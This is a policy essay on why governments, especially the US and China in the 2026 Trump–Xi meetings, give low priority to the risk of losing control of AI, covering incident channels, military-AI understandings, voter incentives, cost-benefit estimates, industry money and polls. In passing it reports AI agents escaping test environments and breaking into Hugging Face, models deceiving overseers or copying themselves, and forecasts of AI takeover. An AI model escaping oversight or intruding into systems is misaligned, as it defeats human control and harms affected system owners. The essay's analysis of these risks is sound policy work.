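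They then talked in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes. The White House had published no readout by the next morning, so the first official account of what both men said came from China's foreign ministry. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's main lines on AI. According to the ministry, Xi said the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, that they could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control". The ministry said Trump replied that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation.

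Trump's reported reply is hard to reconcile with what he had posted that morning. He may well have said something like it to a guest, and Chinese officials chose which of his words to publish. The post is better evidence of his view because he published it himself and addressed it to Americans.

The ministry's account links joint action to misuse, but lists human control as a separate principle with no action attached. "Under human control" could mean either that engineers must be able to shut a system down or that the state must supervise the companies that build it. Still, at least in the Chinese account, Xi raised the subject with Trump in person and Trump had to answer, so loss of control reached level 2 that day.

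The guests at that evening's state dinner included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Altman and Musk had both called for stricter regulation of frontier AI that month. The same week, OpenAI asked governments to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats and emerging vulnerabilities, similar to what Bessent was already negotiating.

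### The two governments' texts compared

The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Chinese government published its own list of results a day later, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight items, after Iran, the two countries' alliance in the Second World War, a tariff reduction worth 30 billion dollars and cooperation against drugs, and just before the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo.

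The sentences on AI match so closely that negotiators must have agreed most of the wording beforehand. The differences are small:

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "established" | the two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
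| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |
| Human control, loss of control, extinction | Absent from the lines on the dialogue and channel | Absent |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government still called it AI in the document that recorded the summit's results. Xi may have agreed as a courtesy to his host. The disagreement over the name is harmless in itself, but it shows how easily two governments can end a meeting with different ideas of what they agreed.

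Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the two governments seem to count their earlier discussions, presumably those led by Bessent and He, as the start of the dialogue.

The last row matters most for loss of control. Xi had used the phrase "human control" in public and, by his own government's account, in the Oval Office, but it appears in neither the Chinese list nor the American lines on the dialogue and channel. This is what one would expect if the American side wanted to avoid any hint of new limits, though neither text shows whether anyone proposed such a phrase. Only the words "risks" and "incidents" could cover loss of control. An AI agent's escape from its test environment is surely an incident, so officials could discuss loss of control through the channel without naming it.

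The dialogue counts as standing talks (level 3) if it keeps meeting. The promise to open a channel is a written commitment (level 4), but a limited one, because it commits the two governments only to communicate. Both results concern AI risk in general, and only the Chinese account of the conversation mentions loss of control by name.

The US and Chinese militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. If an AI system ever set off a military alarm, officers might well use that crisis line first.

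### Progress, or very little?

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups were important because they could help prevent disputes from escalating. On 28 September, the Chinese government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). By October, experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington were discussing practical steps for the dialogue, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported.

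Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters in their competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together." Other analysts told ABC they expected no substantial cooperation soon, though they thought modest steps could lead to deeper ties later.

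Kreps's argument fits the agreement rather well, since everything in it leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. An optimist can answer that cooperation between rivals usually begins this way, and that officials who meet regularly will find it easier to agree on something more difficult after a frightening incident. That is plausible if the talks are allowed to grow, but the American government seemed determined to prevent that. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in response to the agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

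Kratsios objected to governance by international bodies, which a deal between two governments need not involve. But an American official in the dialogue who wanted to propose a shared limit on frontier models would still have to explain to him why it was not a first step towards such governance.

### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, in southern China, during the annual summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the meeting to advance the new dialogue, with an exchange of testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the talks should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between "our two systems".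 He also hoped to exchange good practice on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

This was more specific than the September texts. Testing before release gives a company its best chance to discover that a model deceives its overseers or tries to copy itself, so an exchange of testing methods could directly address loss of control. Bessent's remark about human judgment was also close to Xi's phrase about human control, less than two months after Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Bessent presented the safety talks as risk management between competitors and never suggested that they would slow American companies, which seems to have let him pursue them without contradicting Trump.

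Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese government's English website carried Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) the same day. The article mentions AI in one sentence, which reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control.

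That sentence goes slightly beyond the Chinese account of the Oval Office talks because it presents human control as something for the two countries to coordinate on, whereas in September the shared task was preventing misuse. However, one sentence in a news agency's summary is weak evidence, and Xinhua reports no reply from Trump on the subject. His reported remarks were about keeping relations stable and about Taiwan. The account also does not mention testing methods, so it is unclear how much of Bessent's plan the leaders discussed.

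#### The understanding on military AI

The most striking result came out the next day. Back from China, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at some length, and he described the agreement in three ways that do not quite match:

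- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

If a general orders an attack and then sends out drones that choose their own targets, he respects the third version because a human launched the operation. But he breaks the first because the drones make military decisions with nobody involved. Armies developing autonomous weapons would find the third version easy to accept and the first very hard. "Involved" is also undefined, so it could describe a commander who studies the evidence for an hour or a tired officer who approves every recommendation on the screen.

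Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI, so it does not confirm what Bessent said. He may still be right, because readouts leave things out, as the Chinese one did after Bali. His version is also plausible because Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. More than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how the new understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

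The understanding is therefore best treated as an agenda item (level 2) on which the leaders reportedly agreed. It would become a written commitment if both governments published the same wording. Checking compliance would be harder still, because an inspector cannot easily tell by examining a missile whether a person or a program chose its target.

Keeping humans in the chain of military command addresses only part of the risk of losing control of AI. It lowers the risk in a place where an AI system could do more damage than almost anywhere else. But it does nothing about a model that escapes from a company's own computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because the military had not delegated anything to those agents.

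Bessent, who negotiated the safety talks, said that competition would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to maintain their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models.

### What the dialogue and channel still lack

It is uncertain whether the exchange promised for November took place. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, two days later, mentions no session of the dialogue. Officials sometimes meet without announcing it, and could have done so on the sidelines or later in the month. Missing the date would be a poor sign, but it would hardly end the dialogue in a year when the presidents meet every few months.

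One of the channel's larger gaps is that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Bessent's later phrase, "serious incidents", leaves it unclear which incidents count as serious. The American proposal before the summit covered incidents that threaten national security, which could be a narrow category. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, for instance, posed no obvious threat to China's security. A Chinese official might still want to hear about such a case, because it shows what these agents can do and Chinese companies may soon have similar ones. An American official might see the same facts as a commercial secret or an embarrassment.

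Public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what happens once an alert arrives. The second omission is probably more serious. Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. A government that receives such a warning has to decide within hours whether to believe it, whom to tell and whether to disconnect anything. The sender has to worry that the warning will reveal a weakness. Without rules for sending and handling warnings, officials may well hesitate in the kind of emergency the channel is meant for.

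The lines the two governments agreed also do not address how officials would learn about incidents at companies. Unless companies have to report incidents to their own government quickly, officials can use the channel to share only what they happen to know.

### Miami, December

The fourth meeting should take place at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to the Chinese list of September results, each president intended to attend the summit the other was hosting, and Trump has since attended the one in Shenzhen.

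After their September and November meetings, the presidents had yet to announce a date for the next session of the AI dialogue, say what counts as an incident, or publish a shared text on military decisions. If Bessent described the Shenzhen conversation accurately, the shared text would be the easiest of these to present as a success, because the leaders would only have to write down what they had already agreed.

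The G20 itself is less likely to take up the subject because its host, the American government, has asked the group not to govern AI, as Stan reported in September. Anything Trump and Xi agree on the subject will therefore probably come from their own meeting and appear in two separate summaries.

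## Why leaders put off uncertain disasters

Trump and Xi each have political reasons for how they handle AI, but some pressures would lead almost any national leader to put off dealing with the risk of losing control of it. Leaders have little time. Restricting AI would hurt companies and their customers immediately, while the benefit, avoiding a catastrophe, would be invisible. Nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system, so leaders have no past case to learn from. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from almost zero to near certainty, so a leader can find a respected adviser who supports nearly any policy.

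Uncertain disasters also have no identifiable victims beforehand. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in 1968 that people will send money for an operation on one sick child but hardly react to news that worse hospitals will cause a few more deaths, because nobody knows who will die. Extinction would kill everyone, but there are no bereaved families today who can ask a president to prevent it.

### How a problem reaches the agenda

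John Kingdon, an American political scientist, carried out 247 interviews in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why some subjects get officials' attention and others do not. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that problems, policies and politics usually develop separately, and that a "policy window" opens when they come together. Officials must see a problem, often because of a crisis or a worsening statistic. Specialists must have a workable proposal ready. The politics must be favourable, which depends on the public mood, organised interests and who holds office. Somebody who has been promoting a proposal can then get it adopted before the window closes.

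In September 2026 the problem was plain, since AI agents had broken into real systems and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Bessent had a proposal ready for an incident channel, which Trump could accept because it restricted no company. The same concerns supported a limit on frontier models, but Trump opposed regulation and, as far as anyone knows, nobody had drafted a limit that both governments could sign. Kingdon's account explains fairly well why the summit produced a channel but no limit. However, it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, and he developed it from health and transport policy in one country, whereas a summit agreement needs favourable politics in two countries at once.

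Anthony Downs, an American economist, described how public attention rises and then fades. In a 1972 article about the environment, he set out an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. The problem exists and experts worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that something can be done.
3. People realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
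4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or avoid a subject that feels threatening.
5. The subject gets only occasional attention, though institutions created during the alarm usually survive.

Downs thought this cycle affects problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people, and do not stay exciting. AI meets the first two conditions, because most people have not suffered from it and many find it useful, but it has stayed exciting as new incidents and abilities keep appearing. The four AI summits look like one turn of the cycle, from alarm in 2023 to indifference by early 2026, although changes of host and government explain much of the decline in concern. If Downs was right about the last stage, leaders can do lasting good during an alarm by setting up something that will outlive it. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out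 of the Bletchley summit, has already continued through one such decline.

### What voters reward

Natural disasters can be used to test whether voters reward leaders for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties and similar areas, over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings, disaster damage and its past voting.

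Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. When the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness brought no measurable gain in votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over the long run.

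Presidents spent accordingly, with an average of $3.05 billion a year in federal money going to disaster relief and $195 million to preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly because critics had concentrated on the government's failure to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

The evidence suggests that voters are not simply impatient, despite the word "myopic" in the paper's title. They gave no credit even for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Relief spending won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it funded shared benefits such as clearing debris. There was too little data to tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending if it were also paid directly to individuals.

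Protection against losing control of AI is a shared benefit of this kind, and nobody would receive a payment for it. It would probably win even fewer votes than flood protection, because voters have at least seen floods. However, the study is a limited guide to AI. It covers American presidential elections, so it does not apply to Xi, who does not face voters. Governments also spend heavily on deterring attacks, another shared benefit that nobody can see working, though armed forces bring jobs and contracts to particular places.

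### What a small cut in risk is worth

To value protection of this kind, government economists normally look at how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, for example by buying safety equipment, or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses this $14.2 million figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose current version took effect in March 2026.

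Suppose a disaster would kill all 340 million Americans, and a policy would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The policy would save 340,000 lives in expectation. At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth about $4.8 trillion. Economists usually value future benefits less than present ones. If the whole benefit came ten years from now, it would still be worth about $2.5 trillion after discounting at 7% a year.

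Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and they count only catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. The package passes the test even on assumptions chosen to make it look bad:

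| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions Shulman and Thornley prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe over ten years | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of one life saved | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly reduction for future benefits | 7% | 3% |
| Total benefit to Americans | $646 billion | About $8 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | About $1.60 | About $20 |

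Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are alive now, so this case does not depend on caring about people who are not yet born. They deliberately avoid the argument, common among people who worry about extinction, that losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. They think a democratic government that acted on that argument would have to demand such large sacrifices from its citizens that it would lose their support.

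The weakest number in Shulman and Thornley's argument is their estimate of how much the package would reduce risk. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that all fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgement that nobody can check by measurement. Most of the package's money would go on biological threats, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

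At the official value of a life, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance that all Americans would die by about two in a million. If the benefit were ten years away and discounted by 7% a year, the required reduction would be about four in a million. A sceptic can reply that safety research might achieve nothing, or might help companies build powerful models faster, but would need to be very confident of that to call the money badly spent.

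A pause in AI development is harder to justify, because it might delay medicines and economic growth. A pause that cost Americans $5 trillion would narrowly fail the test if it cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but would pass easily if it cut the risk by one point. Experts dispute these numbers, so the calculation supports paying for research much more clearly than it supports a pause.

Politicians don't have to follow such calculations. Civil servants use them to compare regulations, but few voters have read one, and some people find it distasteful to put a price on a life. The figure of 340,000 lives saved is also an average. The policy would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the disaster, and would otherwise make no difference to whether it happened. Even if the policy worked, people would not see the disaster it had prevented. A president who spent the money would have to defend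 the expense without being able to point to anyone it had saved.

Sharing the cost gives leaders one reason to talk to each other. Shulman and Thornley point out that, on their cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for several countries that shared the bill. However, each country would be better off still if the others paid, so each has a reason to wait for another to start.

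### Whether the danger lies beyond leaders' terms

Leaders are often said to ignore distant dangers because a successor will have to deal with them. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and until recently many forecasters expected the most dangerous AI to arrive after that.

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

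Their main evidence came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that speed-up by November at less than 4%.

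Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher, is even more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano predicts AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. If either forecast is roughly right, the danger falls within Trump's term.

Leaders have reason to be cautious about these dates, because they change a lot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November forecast relies heavily on one estimate about one company. It was published in a hurry and, by its own account, may contain modelling errors. Even if such AI arrives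 in 2027, people won't necessarily lose control of it.

Forecasters should revise their predictions when the evidence changes, but a president will be less willing to listen to an adviser who has given him three different dates for a disaster in one year. Still, Trump could leave the problem to a successor in good conscience only if he were fairly sure that nothing would go badly wrong by January 2029, and the evidence no longer supports that much confidence. The belief that the danger is distant may explain why leaders who have not taken in the new forecasts delay, but it is a poor justification for delaying. A nearer date might not change their incentives much either, since American voters gave no credit for preparedness even when a president finished the work within his term.

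### A faster response to weak encryption

American officials reacted much more quickly to another uncertain danger from AI. On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* described no "immediate and widespread threat", but called on government and industry to upgrade their systems without delay.

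The NSA went further the same day, urging those responsible for the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand attack by future quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It also published guidance on which older methods to find and remove. Eight large technology companies backed the government's call within hours. One cryptography researcher told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

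Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. Both companies moved their switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Like loss of control, this danger was technical and uncertain, came from frontier models, and had no victims officials could name. They acted anyway, so those features alone can't explain why leaders neglect loss of control. The clearest difference is that a remedy already existed or, in Kingdon's terms, the policy was ready when the problem appeared. The new encryption standards use different mathematics, which the discoveries do not affect, and in June Trump had signed an order setting deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest, so officials only had to ask people to hurry.

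Changing encryption was politically easier too. Each owner of a computer system can do it without asking China to do the same, and no AI company has to slow down. The NSA could also present the work as defence against foreign adversaries, which it said were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for a remedy in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024, long before anybody needed them urgently. Researchers have also worked for years on controlling AI, but they have no equivalent standard that a government could tell companies to adopt.

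The response was less impressive in other ways. The companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government took to act. The agencies named no broken algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that NIST had published only one short statement, not linked from its home page, and that the public had to work from "breadcrumbs". Changing the encryption will take much longer than announcing the change. But agencies could do most of this without using much of the president's time, whereas a limit on frontier models covering both countries would need Trump and Xi to agree.

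### The case for giving it low priority

A well-informed leader could still give loss of control a low priority. Estimates of its probability rest on judgement, and a government cannot rearrange its priorities for every catastrophe that some experts put at 5%. Pandemics, by contrast, have a historical record. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics about as bad as Covid-19 have come roughly once a century, and cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. From this they calculate that cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. That figure doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event, so a minister with another billion to spend has a good argument for spending it on preventing pandemics.

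Experts also disagree about what a leader should ask for. Some want a pause, some want compulsory tests and others want more research. A badly designed rule could slow the more careful companies and leave the less careful ones ahead. By waiting, governments would learn more about which dangers are real and which rules work. Critics of extinction warnings argue that people will have several chances to step in before an AI system becomes unstoppable, which Swoboda and colleagues call the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument".

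Fraud and cyberattacks are hurting people now. When AI researchers were asked in 2024 to name their greatest worry, most did not choose extinction or loss of control. Officials in Africa and elsewhere also have a better idea of what to do about familiar harms than about these risks. A leader who puts familiar harms first is helping people who are already affected, with tools that already work to some degree.

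These are good reasons not to spend a whole summit on a pause that neither government wants, but much weaker reasons to do nothing. The calculations above suggest that a few billion dollars for research would be worthwhile even if the danger were very small, and an incident channel costs less. Waiting to learn more is sensible only if somebody is collecting the information and governments could act on it in time. If the November forecasts are even partly right, governments may have little time to act after a clear warning. The lack of an agreed remedy is also partly due to the issue's low priority, since governments rarely pay officials to draft rules on a subject their leaders ignore.

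### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction does harm. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, such talk feeds hype, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for regulating themselves, and shifts the attention of companies and politicians to the future, so governments neglect the harm that AI does today. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said it also encourages countries to race each other. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that it helps political leaders distract from their failure to deal with present problems.

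Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the claim about hype. They add that even if talk of extinction did increase investment, the extra money need not be a distraction, because it could pay for work on both present and future harms. They also doubt that executives control the discussion, since academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk alongside executives.

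Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument directly in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants different news headlines about AI, some presenting it as a catastrophic risk, some describing its immediate effects on society and others its benefits. Participants then said how worried they were about various dangers.

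Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because people read only a few headlines rather than living through months of alarming news. Whichever headlines they saw, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

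The experiments also measured worry, while a head of government has to ration time. If Trump and Xi spend ten minutes on loss of control, they have ten fewer minutes for something else. So the distraction argument could be right about a summit even if it is wrong about the public. The AI summits give it little support, however. Governments dropped catastrophe from the final texts in Paris and New Delhi but did not replace it with firm limits on present harms, and even the promises on those harms in the New Delhi declaration were voluntary.

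## Political and economic pressures in the United States

Almost any leader would hesitate to use money or political support on a danger as uncertain as loss of control. An American president has further reasons to hesitate. Share prices depend heavily on a few AI companies, people who own or run AI firms fund election campaigns, and the president's officials treat AI as a contest with China. These pressures do not always stop the government from restricting AI. In June 2026, it forced one of the world's most capable models off the market three days after its release.

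### What the AI boom is worth to a president

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, together invested about $97 billion in buildings and equipment in 2020. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), they invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and should pass $800 billion in 2026. That would for the first time exceed the cash their businesses generate, so they increasingly lease and borrow, which also gives banks, private lenders and property funds a stake in the boom. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of American AI investment from 2025 to 2032, about 3.6% of GDP a year, which would be a larger share than the country once spent on canals, railways or highways.

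The effect on growth has been much smaller than these sums suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to Barack Obama, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate an economy without the data-centre boom. He estimates that the construction boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which do not add to American output.

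The stock market has added about as much again, because people whose shares have gone up spend more. Together the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year, and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would be a painful slowdown but not a recession.

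Furman stresses that this is only one model, and he leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Those gains may be large one day, but Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that both the gains and the effects on jobs appear small so far. They did most of their analysis by June.

A president who thinks that any slowdown in AI would wreck the economy is therefore probably wrong, at least about the next year or two. He has better reason to worry about the stock market. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Share prices depend on profits that investors expect years from now, so a serious plan to limit frontier models could push prices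 down as soon as Trump announced it, long before any data centre closed. Most Americans own some shares, often through a retirement account, and would notice the fall.

Little business investment is growing outside data centres, computers and communications equipment. Excluding these, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on building factories dropped by 22% in a year. Trump promised to bring factories back, so losing data centre construction, the one kind that is booming, would hurt him politically.

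However, a limit on frontier models would not necessarily end the boom. Companies also use data centres to run existing models, and demand for those models would continue. Investors might not distinguish at first between developing new models and running existing ones.

### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their owners also tried to influence who sits in Congress, mainly through super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats before the elections of 3 November 2026. That is about one ten-thousandth of what the five largest investors were due to spend on buildings and equipment that year, so the industry could easily afford more.

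The money came mostly from two rival networks, each with one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. Figures from Stan, from Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, show how far apart they were:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
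| Donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit, on condition that it not use them on elections |
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th district | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
| A general-election race | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), who lost | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Colorado House), who lost |

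Opponents of AI regulation targeted Bores because he had helped write New York's RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, OpenAI's and Andreessen's side spent its money mainly to block state rules like this one and punish the politicians who push for them. The opponents spent $8.1 million to defeat Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher, another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

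After that race the industry became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The November results do not show that voters supported regulation. Public First called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against it, but most Republicans backed by either Public First's network or the industry's lost, including Rhett Marques of Alabama, whom Public First had supported with $960,000 in his primary. Exit polls found that voters preferred the Democrats on almost every issue, so these Republicans would have struggled anyway (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues*). White also found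 that the side supported by AI or cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but most of the money in those races came from cryptocurrency groups, including more than $64 million in Ohio alone.

Campaign money affects members of Congress far more than it affects Trump, who cannot run again. Most of it was spent on a dispute over domestic rules, so wanting to avoid offending the super PAC Leading the Future gives a senator no reason to favour a particular US position in talks between Trump and Xi. The money affects diplomacy indirectly, mainly by influencing whether Congress makes companies report incidents that officials could then tell China about.

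### What voters fear and what they vote on

Most Americans told pollsters in the autumn of 2026 that they were worried about AI, including the possibility that it could end humanity:

| Poll | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September | AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% in favour |
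| The Economist and YouGov | 18–21 September | Whether AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans agree |
| CBS News | September | The pace of AI development | Most want it slower, but not stopped |

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the highest figure for worry. Two weeks earlier, another poll found that 63% of Americans feared AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The gap may come from the wording, since people "concerned" about a potential threat can feel anything from mild unease to dread. Both polls also came out in the month when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news.

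Respondents to a Quinnipiac poll worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that the public is hopeful about scientific advances but afraid for its jobs. A politician responding to these worries would start with fraud and unemployment, and might never address loss of control.

Worry also differs from salience, which is how much an issue weighs against others when people vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey shortly before the midterms put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. On election day, a poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states found that about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP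 Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

War also competes for leaders' attention. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a briefing from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes Iran as the administration's main national security issue in September. The Iran war affects voters mainly through fuel prices, which worried a majority of them on election day.

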